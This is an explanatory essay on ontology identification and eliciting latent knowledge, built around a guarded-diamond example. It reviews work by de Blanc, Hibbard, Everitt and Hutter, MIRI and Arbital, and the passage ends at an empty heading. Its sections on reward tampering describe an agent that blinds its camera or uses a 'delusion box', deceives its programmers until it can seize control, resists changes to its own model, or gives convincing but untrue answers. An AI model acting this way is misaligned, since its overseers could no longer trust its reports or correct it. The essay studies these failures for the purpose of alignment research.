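# From ontological crises to eliciting latent knowledge: how researchers have tried to find human concepts inside an AI's world model

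## World models, goals and why observations are not enough

Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside an AI system's model of the world, the things a person's goal refers to. People state goals in terms of diamonds, patients or money. A system that learns from data may predict what happens to all of these using representations that nobody chose and that people can't easily read. Anyone who wants such a system to protect a diamond has to work out which part of its model, if any, represents the diamond. A closely related problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train a system to report what it knows about things its questioners cannot observe.

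One example introduces most of the terms. A diamond sits on a pedestal in a guarded room, and its owner wants it to stay there. A camera points at the pedestal, and a computer controls the doors and alarms. Researchers have repeatedly used diamonds as an example. The diamond maximizer, a thought experiment from 2014 to 2016, was a machine with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) places its diamond in a building called the SmartVault.

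### Agents, models and latent variables

The computer in the guarded room is an agent, which *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines as any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. A utility function expresses the goal by assigning a number to each possible outcome, say 1 if the diamond is in the room at midnight and 0 if it is gone. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities.

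To work out those probabilities, the agent needs a world model, meaning whatever inside it lets it predict its environment. The model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. The owner's ontology includes diamonds, thieves and doors. Another model of the same room might have one entry for each point in space, recording what is there, as in an example from Christiano and colleagues. It would have no entry for "where the diamond is", but a short calculation from the other entries would give the diamond's location.

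Whether the diamond is in the room is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that an observer does not see directly but that helps explain what they do see, in this case the camera image. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the planet Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle observed it through a telescope.

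A Bayes net is a diagram of such variables. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the value of the first. In the guarded room, one arrow runs to "image" from "diamond present" and another from "photograph taped over the lens", and the image shows a diamond if either is true. If, for illustration, the diamond is there with probability 0.9 and a photograph independently covers the lens with probability 0.05, the image shows a diamond with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.95) = 0.905. Someone who sees a diamond in the image should then believe that the real one is there with probability 0.9 / 0.905, or about 0.994. If they also know that a photograph covers the lens, the probability returns to 0.9, because the image would show a diamond whether or not the real one was there.

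### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The net above came from a person who already had the concept of a diamond. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that starts without any such concepts, because its hypotheses are simply all computer programs. Write the camera's video so far as a string of bits $x$. Every program whose output begins with $x$ is a possible explanation of the video, and it receives a weight that halves with each extra bit of its length. Adding up the weights gives

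$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), $U(p)=x*$ means that the output of program $p$ starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. As new frames arrive, programs that predicted something else drop out and the rest keep their relative weights. The idea of setting prior probabilities by program length goes back to Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present it as a union of two old maxims, Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and Occam's preference for the simplest. No real machine can carry it out, since the sum runs over infinitely many programs. A computer can approach the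 right value from below, but never learns how close it has come.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take in actions and put out observations and rewards, weighted by simplicity as before. It chooses the action that leads to the highest expected total reward under the whole weighted mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. The paper notes that other agents may do better in a particular environment, but none earns more on average over all computable environments weighted this way. AIXI is also uncomputable. It matters to the diamond's owner that the reward reaches AIXI through the same input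 stream as the camera image, because this makes AIXI's goal a function of that stream. Some of the programs in the mixture may well contain a structure that behaves like a diamond, but AIXI's goal doesn't refer to that structure.

### What goes wrong with a goal about the picture

Suppose the owner rewards the computer whenever the camera shows a diamond, and the computer compares two plans. If it locks the doors, the diamond stays in place with probability 0.95, and the camera shows whether it is there. If it tapes a photograph of a diamond over the lens, the camera is certain to show a diamond, but a thief takes the real one with probability 0.6. The photograph plan earns the higher expected reward, 1 against 0.95, even though the diamond stays in place with probability only 0.4. The computer predicts the risk of theft correctly, but its goal gives the theft no weight, so better prediction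 would only help it find more plans like this.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) built a small grid world with the same structure. An agent's reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can push real diamonds there, or step on a special tile that adds a fake diamond to its field of view, like a picture stuck to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

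*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) restates a general argument that Ring and Orseau had given the same year. In this argument, an agent may have access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own observations. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $r$, which is less than 1, be the average reward for acting without the box. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least $P$, because the box gives the full reward of 1 if it exists. Refusing to use it has an expected reward of at most $rP + (1-P)$, even if we generously assume that the agent gets full reward when the box doesn't exist. The agent therefore expects more reward from using the box whenever $P$ exceeds $1/(2-r)$. If $r$ is 0.95, the agent has to be about 95 percent sure that the box exists, and it can become that sure by exploring. Hibbard points out that the original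 arguments are not complete proofs, but they apply to reward-seeking agents however those agents form their predictions.

The owner could install more cameras, each pointing at the others. Christiano and colleagues grant that this may help, but they think it would work against a capable enough planner only by luck, and they dislike having to add sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. The owner could also punish the computer for touching the lens. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that punishment would give the agent a reason to deceive its programmers until it could take control safely. An agent that blinds the camera also loses information it may need for its own plans, and Everitt and colleagues agree that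 this weakens the incentive when the agent and the reward function share a camera. With separate cameras, the agent can blind the reward function's camera without losing that information.

The best reply is to reward the whole record of actions and observations instead of the latest frame. The record shows the computer sending the command to tape over the lens, so a reward function could in principle give no reward for what follows. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function of this kind exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the job, because the function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. But someone who could write the policy down would hardly need the reward function. The case against goals defined on observations is therefore practical. Such a goal can be right, but to write it the owner must already know which sequences of actions and images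 go with a safe diamond, and the owner does not know this for plans too complicated to follow. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over complete histories. An owner who had the right function could use it there, but how to find that function remains open.

### Pointing the goal at the model

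Hibbard proposed to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then scores the hidden states $z$ of that model, weighting each by its probability:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

In the guarded room, the score would depend on the probability that the diamond is present. The camera still matters, but as evidence.

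Hibbard worked through a toy environment in which three true-or-false variables run through a fixed cycle, with a 1 percent chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and can overwrite what it sees with values it chooses. It scores a point whenever its action matches the third variable, which it cannot see. If it overwrote its view, it would have to guess from outdated information, because a slip might have happened since. That would lower its expected score, so it leaves its view alone. Hibbard notes that the result rests on examples, with no proof for a broad class of agents, and that in a world without slips, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe it.

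A drawback of the proposal is that a designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. Hibbard's solution was to write a description, "the environment variable that is not observed", which the agent would match against whatever model it learned. In a world of three variables, exactly one fits, but in a richer world none might fit, or several might. Hibbard suggested that descriptions for real agents could combine text, images and sounds, and assumed that some algorithm would do the matching, which is most of the difficulty for the owner of the diamond.

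### What a trained network offers instead

A programmer who writes a simulation of the guarded room by hand will create a named variable for the diamond's position, which the utility function can then refer to. Modern predictors are instead trained neural networks. A neural network turns input numbers, such as the pixels of past frames, into output numbers, such as the pixels of the next one, through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights are fixed once training ends.

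Gradient descent finds the weights. The network starts from random ones and makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss, $L$, measures how far the prediction was from the frame that the camera really recorded. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight $w$, and the training program moves every weight a small step downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

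where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Repeated over a great many examples, this can produce an excellent predictor. At no point does anyone tell the network what a diamond is, and no activation carries a label. The presence of the diamond might show up in a single number or in a pattern spread over thousands of them.

A fact might also be missing from the world model altogether. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent a fact only if some possible future observation would reveal it. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake so good that no later frame could differ, gradient descent does not push the model to tell the two apart.

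Genewein and colleagues argue that training a very large network to predict internet-scale data can count as approximating Solomonoff's universal method with limited computing resources, though they call the gap between theory and practice significant. Unlike the ideal method, such a network exists, so someone looking for the diamond can examine its activations. Christiano and colleagues often reason as if the predictor were a Bayes net, but they acknowledge that a real predictor will be messier, with rules of thumb and perhaps different models for different situations.

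### Three questions about the diamond

Soares and Fallenstein use the term "ontology identification" for the problem of finding what in a world model corresponds to the diamond. Their example shows why defining the goal precisely does not solve this problem. Suppose the owner defines diamond exactly, as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the world model is a program that simulates atoms, one can at least imagine searching it for that arrangement. But if the program simulates quantum physics, it may contain nothing that corresponds to an atom in any simple way.

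When an AI's world model changes, its goal may no longer refer to the diamond. Everitt and colleagues give a small example. One model encodes 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1). A retrained model lists the states in the opposite order, so it encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number now favours the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the room has moved. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to stop its own model from changing. De Blanc considers the harder case, in which the new model has no counterpart for the old terms, so the goal becomes undefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

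The owner could ask the system whether the diamond is there, but the answer might not reflect what the system's model contains. The diamond's presence is latent for the owner, so the owner cannot mark the answer right or wrong in the cases that matter. This problem can remain even when the human and the system have the same sensor data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The operator has every measurement the drone has but cannot interpret the laser data, and the drone's system may judge the size and distance of objects far better than the operator can. The system could also learn to give answers that the operator would find convincing.

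The three questions can have different answers for the same system. An owner who had found which activations represent the diamond could use them to check whether it was there, without asking the system. An owner whose system answered honestly would not need to find those activations. Either owner would have to check again after further training.

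## 2011: translating a goal from an old world model to a new one

An agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can write this goal as a function of their movement. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, its new world model may contain nothing that corresponds to an atom, leaving the function without an input. De Blanc opened a 2011 paper with this example of an ontological crisis and proposed a way to translate the goal automatically. Christiano and colleagues, who took up ontology identification ten years later, know of no earlier writeup of the problem.

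An agent with a goal about its own inputs, such as AIXI, would never face such a crisis, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. De Blanc rejects this option because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the agent's builders want done in the world, as the taped-over lens illustrates. An agent could also keep its first ontology forever, but de Blanc thinks it would not be very powerful. The paper therefore considers an agent that starts with a model its programmers understand and have written a utility function for, and later replaces that model with a better one. De Blanc's method compares the two models as wholes, so it does not need a description of the goal like the one Hibbard relied on.

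### Two corridors

The method works on finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the new state produces an observation. Each action $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the action leads from state $j$ to state $i$. The output matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state.

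In the paper's example, the agent believes that it is standing in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The whole model fits in a small table:

| Square | A step left leads to | A step right leads to | The agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | Second | Left end |
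| Second | First | Third | Neither end |
| Third | Second | Fourth | Neither end |
| Fourth | Third | Fourth | Right end |

Each move has only one possible result, so each column of the matrices has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In the matrix for moving right, for example, the first column has its 1 in the second row. The two middle columns of the output matrix are identical because the two interior squares look alike.

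The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four squares are (0, 0, 0, 1). It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should still go to the right end. A little less plausibly, it might stop one square short because the corridor is longer than it thought, but any other answer seems wrong.

### Searching for a map

Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The utility function $U$ accepts only old states, so the agent needs a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into old ones. De Blanc makes the map stochastic, which means that it gives a probability distribution over old states instead of a single state. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

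$$(U\circ\phi)(s)=\sum_{t\in O_0}\phi(t\mid s)\,U(t)$$

De Blanc wants $\phi$ to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical after renaming the states, $\phi$ should be that renaming. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should be nearly a renaming. De Blanc argues that two models of the same reality should each resemble it, and so should resemble each other. The argument is reasonable for two corridors, but much less so for classical and quantum physics, the case that motivated the paper.

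De Blanc makes "nearly" precise using bisimulation, an idea from computer science that requires each model to be able to simulate the other. This takes a second map, from old states to new ones, which the paper writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. One can then predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model with $\phi$, applying the action there, and translating the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce the same observations.

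The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution $P$ with an approximation $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is zero when the two agree and infinite when $Q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen under $P$. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps minimises

$$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x\|\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D_{KL}(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D_{KL}(A_0\|A_1\phi^{-1})$$

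The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, so the matrix sizes don't fit. This section instead compares $A_1$ with $A_0\phi$, as the paper's text does.

### Where the goals end up

A hill-climbing program searched for the maps. It started from random values, and a program of this kind keeps making small changes that lower the total until none does. In the best result of ten runs, $\phi$ had these entries, with a column for each new square and a row for each old one:

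| | New first | New second | New third | New fourth | New fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old second | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old third | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one. The squares next to the ends map to the two old interior squares, and the middle square maps about half to each. Multiplying the old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) by the matrix of these mappings gives the new utilities (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still heads for the right end.

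This is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the right end. A programmer could have written the goal as "observe the right end" and needed no translation. A goal about the interior squares is a better test, since they look the same. De Blanc does not work through such a goal, but we can do so using the printed $\phi$. If the agent wants to stand in the third square, its old utilities are (0, 0, 1, 0), and the new ones are (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The agent now prefers the fourth square and values the third about half as much. That is right if the programmer meant "next to the right end", but wrong if the programmer meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions refer to the same square in a corridor of four, so we cannot tell from the old model or the old utility function which one the programmer meant.

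The two models also simulate each other less well than the paper suggests. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. An interior square of the old model comes back as itself with probability about 0.85, but the middle square of the new model does so with probability only 0.276, and otherwise nearly always comes back as one of its neighbours. Predictions made by way of the old model are also inaccurate. In the new model, a step right from the middle square leads to the fourth square, but the prediction puts the agent there with probability 0.36 and at the right end with probability 0.496. No choice of maps could make a four-square corridor behave exactly like a five-square one.

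In an online discussion of de Blanc's paper, one reader asked why it used this divergence, whose value changes if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped. The paper gives no reason, but the choice affects the map. Suppose $\phi$ sent the middle square entirely to the old second square, and the left ends still mapped to each other. Translated through the old model, a step left from the middle square would lead to the left end. In the new model, that step leads to the second square, to which the translation would give zero probability, so the divergence would be infinite. Splitting the middle square avoids this. With a measure that stays finite in such cases, the map might not have split the square.

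Colthurst (2013) doubted that $U\circ\phi$ is what the agent should want, even when the map is right. Suppose an agent prefers higher positions on a line numbered 0 to 9, then finds that each position really contains ten smaller ones. If every new position inherits the value of the old one that contains it, the utility rises in steps, and the agent is indifferent among the ten positions on each step. Colthurst preferred a smooth slope, and suggested getting it by giving the agent preferences about utility functions themselves, for example that nearby states should have similar values. A reply to the post pointed out that de Blanc's map averages over old states and so need not produce jumps. In the corridor example, averaging smooths the values only partly. If the old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones are worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The middle square gets a sensible value,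 but the first and last steps are still about twice as large as the two in the middle.

Colthurst also thought that an agent would seldom have to search for $\phi$, because evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities. This seems right for theories that scientists write down, but it helps less with a neural network, where gradient descent changes the weights and nobody states how the new representation relates to the old.

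### What the method needs

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. A model with twenty yes-or-no facts has $2^{20}$ states, about a million, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. Hill-climbing also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves even though better ones exist. A worse map can give the agent a different goal. This mistake is easy to spot in a corridor but would be very hard to notice in a model with a million states.

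The programmers have to understand the old model to write a utility function for it. The method is attractive because they don't have to understand the new one, but they do need a list of its states and the probabilities of moving between them. A trained network gives them activations and weights instead. The agent's actions and sensors must also stay the same, because the method uses observations to relate the two models. If the agent had a new camera, its output matrix would have different rows, which couldn't be compared with the old ones. De Blanc leaves new sensors, time steps of different lengths and continuous models to later work.

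Christiano and colleagues raise a more basic objection: they think the method fails on much the same counterexample as their own proposals. Suppose the world is in state X, where someone has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks like state Y. A good translation would map X to "a situation where the sensors look like Y". But mapping X to Y reproduces the behaviour that the human model predicts, so the search ranks that translation higher.

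In a small version of the guarded room, the owner's model has three states: the diamond is there, the pedestal is empty, or a photograph covers the lens. The owner assumes that a photograph is always recognizable as one. The new model adds a fourth state, in which the diamond is gone and a perfect photograph covers the lens. The only action is to wait, which changes nothing. If $\phi$ maps the fourth state to the empty pedestal or the recognizable photograph, the predicted image is certainly wrong and the divergence is infinite. If $\phi$ maps it to "the diamond is there", the images match. The only divergence then comes from the reverse map, $\phi^{-1}$, which has to divide "the diamond is there" equally between the real diamond and the perfect fake. That adds $2\ln 2$, about 1.39, to the total. The method therefore picks the second map, and a goal of keeping the diamond becomes a goal that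 the perfect fake satisfies equally well.

The translated goal therefore scores the room as a person watching the camera would. The "human simulator" in the 2021 work on eliciting latent knowledge has the same fault. Christiano and colleagues add that this would probably not surprise de Blanc, who never claimed to have a solution for the worst case.

### How people cope

De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their own ontologies change. Wei Dai took up the question in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) with a story about a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model consists of everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of them as input. A prankster upgrades the model to one based on particle physics, so the utility function receives the wrong type of input and the robot crashes.

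Wei Dai thinks people can learn particle physics without an ontological crisis because they never replace their everyday world model with it. They still think in terms of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, keep their values attached to those things, and use physics only in the few situations where it improves a prediction. They therefore never have to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain or themselves. Wei Dai doubts that this would still work in a future where someone might have countless copies or merge into a group mind.

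The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of people and matter is much like a world of gods, people and matter in which the number of gods is zero. If that is right, engineers may find few human examples of a successful translation to copy. Wei Dai takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation of human values exists, but also hopes that one general algorithm might let an agent move from any ontology to any other.

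Two comments under Wei Dai's post are relevant to that hope. According to one, the problem has too many solutions, since many different translations would leave the robot collecting change in its original surroundings. The third square of the corridor is a small example of this. In the other, the commenter proposes that human values already apply to the physical world, because a brain turns the world into a picture made of people and objects and then judges the picture. Together, these two steps assign a value to any physical state. This is $U\circ\phi$ with ordinary perception as the map, so it has the same weakness. Someone fooled by a photograph of a diamond would value it as a real one.

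### An agent that never changes its ontology

A crisis happens only to an agent that replaces one ontology with another, and a designer could prevent this by defining the agent's prior probabilities and its utility function over the same set of possible worlds. Evidence can then shift probability among those worlds but never take the agent outside them, so the utility function assigns a value to every world the agent considers.

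This removes the crisis, though the goal may still come to refer to the wrong thing. Suppose an agent that can only consider worlds made of classical atoms sees the results of quantum experiments. If it can consider only simple worlds, none of them fits, and it grows more and more confused. If it can consider complicated ones, it might conclude that it is connected to an enormous classical computer that simulates quantum physics. It would then predict its observations well, but its temperature goal would apply to the atoms of that imaginary world instead of to the room. AIXI-atomic, a later thought experiment, concerns such an agent.

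The objection applies less to De Blanc's plan for practical use than to the story of a sudden discovery. In that plan, the agent assigns probabilities to many ontologies from the start, and the programmers' utility function is translated into all of them before the agent is turned on. The agent never has to abandon a goal while running, but the designers still need a correct map for every ontology. De Blanc also considers a single model in which only some states have utilities and the agent extends them to the rest. Christiano and colleagues study one trained predictor instead of an agent that changes its ontology as it learns, and regard this as mostly a difference in framing.

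## 2014 to 2016: finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program

De Blanc's map could translate a goal only between two models whose states could be listed. In their 2014 research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein posed the problem of ontology identification for world models in general. They asked how to identify a goal's ontology in a world model that may use a different one, and which types of world model make this possible.

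They placed ontology identification under "realistic world-models", a topic about stating exactly what task an agent in the real world faces. The same topic includes naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself. Methods for teaching a system human values come later in the agenda. Ontology identification can be studied without them because the problem arises even for someone who knows exactly what they want.

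MIRI chose its problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the task were far simpler. In a 2015 post about its approach, MIRI imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, attached to robotic factories, and asked how to program it to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody had a method for doing this. The post contrasts the problem with chess, where programmers at least knew what they were approximating. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No machine could finish that search, and a program did not beat the world champion until 46 years after Shannon's paper.

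### Scoring what happens instead of what the agent sees

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, started from an existing measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had scored an agent $A$ by the rewards it collects across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones:

$$\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,R_M(A)$$

Each environment $M$ is a program, $\langle M\rangle$ is its length in bits, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward the agent collects there. The definition reserves a fixed part of each observation for the reward, so in principle $R_M(A)$ is easy to compute by running the program and adding up the rewards.

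Soares argued that a measure of how well an agent achieves goals in the world must depend on the environment history, meaning the program $M$ together with the record $h$ of all actions and observations. If the goal is diamond, the reward term would be replaced by a function $D(M,h)$ that returns the amount of diamond, added up over time. But the definition reserves no part of $M$ for diamonds, so $D$ would have to find whatever in the program corresponds to atoms.

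A program that accurately simulates quantum physics should still contain something that corresponds to atoms, much as a model made of atoms contains something that corresponds to water. Soares expected the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases. He also did not want the measure to rely on current physics, since scientists of earlier centuries had thought the world was Newtonian. The measure would have to work on models whose physics nobody had foreseen.

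Soares was describing how an outsider would rate an agent. An agent that chose its actions by how much diamond they would produce would need the same function, because AIXI's hypotheses about the world are the same kind of program.

### Why diamond

In *Diamond maximizer*, Soares's colleague Yudkowsky (2015) turned this into the design challenge of describing a program that, on a large enough computer, would make about as much diamond as is physically possible. A system might fail to pursue a goal such as human flourishing because the goal is hard to write down and was described poorly. Yudkowsky chose diamond to rule out that explanation.

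Yudkowsky defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. It counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the sum of the time each carbon atom spends in this state. A reader caught an error in one version of the definition, which required three bonds instead of four and so described graphite.

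Yudkowsky also defined a simpler, "unreflective" version of the challenge, in which the agent runs on a computer outside the physical world, connected to it only by inputs and outputs, and doesn't have to deal with other agents that might predict its behaviour. This removes questions about how the agent should reason about itself or choose a strategy against others. Yudkowsky thought the main remaining difficulty was probably ontology identification. In a comment, Paul Christiano doubted that making diamonds was much easier than achieving the goals people really care about.

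A longer article, *Ontology identification problem*, works through the challenge on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky started to explain such topics. It distinguishes two things the programmers might not know. They might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since unknown particles could underlie quarks. Or they might know the physics perfectly but have no idea how the agent's model represents it.

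### Why no general rule works on AIXI's programs

The obvious starting point is to replace AIXI's reward with a count of diamonds. Arbital uses AIXI-tl, a finite variant that considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run in less than time $t$. The attempt fails because AIXI tests a program only by its output. Programmers can interpret that output because it has to match the format of the camera's data, but a program can do its intermediate work in any format.

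Suppose one program stores the guarded room atom by atom, while another uses some unrelated scheme, and both produce the same images after every possible sequence of actions. AIXI treats the two programs alike, except that it weights them by length. A rule that correctly counts diamonds in the first program might return nonsense for the second.

Arbital describes an extreme case in which a program predicts the camera's data by simulating a large universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves, then giving that civilisation a reason to predict the data. To find the amount of real diamond, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilisation, decode its thoughts and find its concept of diamond, if it had one. This would succeed only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there was in the world outside the simulation.

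This is also why unlimited computing power solves some problems but not this one. MIRI's post describes an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A brute-force program could become very good at answering by considering every hypothesis about the box up to some length, discarding those that had made wrong predictions, and giving the answers with the highest predicted score. The score is an output of each hypothesis, so the program can use it without examining how the hypothesis works. Ranking plans by how much diamond they produce requires that examination, and MIRI did not know how to build a world model that allowed it, even by brute force.

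### A universe made only of classical atoms

To avoid the trouble caused by hypotheses that can take any form, the programmers could require a single form. Arbital gives the example of programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. In their agent's model, every atom is an entry with a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 entries whose list contains exactly four other type-6 entries. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic, and its hypotheses are simulations of entire universes made of such atoms.

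The example needs two further assumptions. Classical physics disagrees with experiments that physicists had done by 1900. For instance, it predicts that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. So Arbital lets the simulation include ad hoc rules that reproduce everything the programmers have observed. A simulated universe also doesn't specify the agent's location. Arbital assumes that each universe contains exactly one enormous computer, which runs the agent, and that the agent knows how to convert the simulated light reaching its camera into camera data.

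Choosing an action is then straightforward. If $W$ is the set of classical universes and $h$ is the history so far, the value of action $a$ is

$$V(a)=\sum_{w\in W}P(w\mid h)\,D(w,a)$$

where $D(w,a)$ is the amount of diamond expected in universe $w$ after the action. The function that nobody could write for arbitrary programs is now a simple count.

The agent then sees results from experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. Like the agent with the temperature goal, it concludes that a gigantic classical computer is simulating quantum physics, because this is the simplest hypothesis in $W$ that fits the results. It therefore tries to maximise diamond in the universe it thinks contains this computer. A factory that filled the real world with diamond would not directly count towards its goal, because the agent would see the factory's products as patterns in the computer's memory. According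 to Arbital, it is not obvious what the agent would do instead.

Allowing the agent to consider quantum universes would not be enough to fix this. Suppose that the set of hypotheses now includes a set $Q$ of quantum universes, and that the utility function returns the same value $c$ for all of them because it finds no type-6 entries there. The value of an action becomes

$$V(a)=c\,P(Q\mid h)+\sum_{w\in W}P(w\mid h)\,D(w,a)$$

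The first term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action comes out best. Even if the agent is 99.9999 percent sure it lives in a quantum universe, the remaining 0.0001 percent determines everything it does. As Arbital points out, an agent that gives quantum universes zero probability behaves exactly like one that considers them all equally valuable.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the same failure in a system that learns its goal from labelled examples. The programmers label outcomes by how much diamond they contain, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's initial model. Once the system has a nuclear model of physics, the tool may find no atoms, in which case the system can no longer apply the labels, even though they are still correct.

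Programmers today know about quantum mechanics and would not make this particular mistake, but Arbital argues that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may have more to discover. It recommends a design that doesn't depend on knowing the true physics in advance, or at least an explicit warning if the design does.

### Utility rebinding

A sensible diamond maximizer that learned about nuclei would conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons. It would update its utility function to match and keep making diamond. Arbital calls this utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of a goal when the world model changes so that the goal still refers to the same things. According to the article, there was not yet even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's map is arguably one, though only for small models.

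The new model also includes distinctions that the old goal does not cover. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight, which makes the atom heavier without changing the chemical bonds it forms. Programmers who thought atoms were indivisible could not have said whether carbon-14 should count as carbon, because their definition did not mention neutrons. Yudkowsky's own definition allows any number of neutrons, but he could stipulate this because he already knew about isotopes.

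The question of whether carbon-14 counts may seem trivial, so Arbital compares it with one people care about. Someone who values persons, and has met only humans and objects such as rocks, can easily tell which things are persons. Then they learn that minds depend on brains with many parts, and that chimpanzees share some of humans' brain parts and abilities but not others. They may know all the facts about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide how much chimpanzees matter. Any new definition of "person" in terms of brain parts implies an answer, even if its author didn't intend one. The choice is therefore partly about values, and a better theory of world models would not settle it. Arbital suggests first solving the part without this complication, such as how to rebind the goal to carbon-12 if it were the only isotope. It also suggests separately working out how to detect doubtful cases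 and refer them to people.

Arbital predicts that builders will meet the problem long before an agent discovers new physics. An agent with limited computing power would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when designing a reactor, instead of always simulating every atom. It would also keep looking for representations that need less computation. Suppose the programmers have found the entry in its model that tracks carbon and written the goal in terms of it. The agent then merges that entry with several others because it can predict just as well that way. The goal no longer refers to anything, even though nothing about diamonds or anyone's theory of physics has changed.

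### Proposed routes

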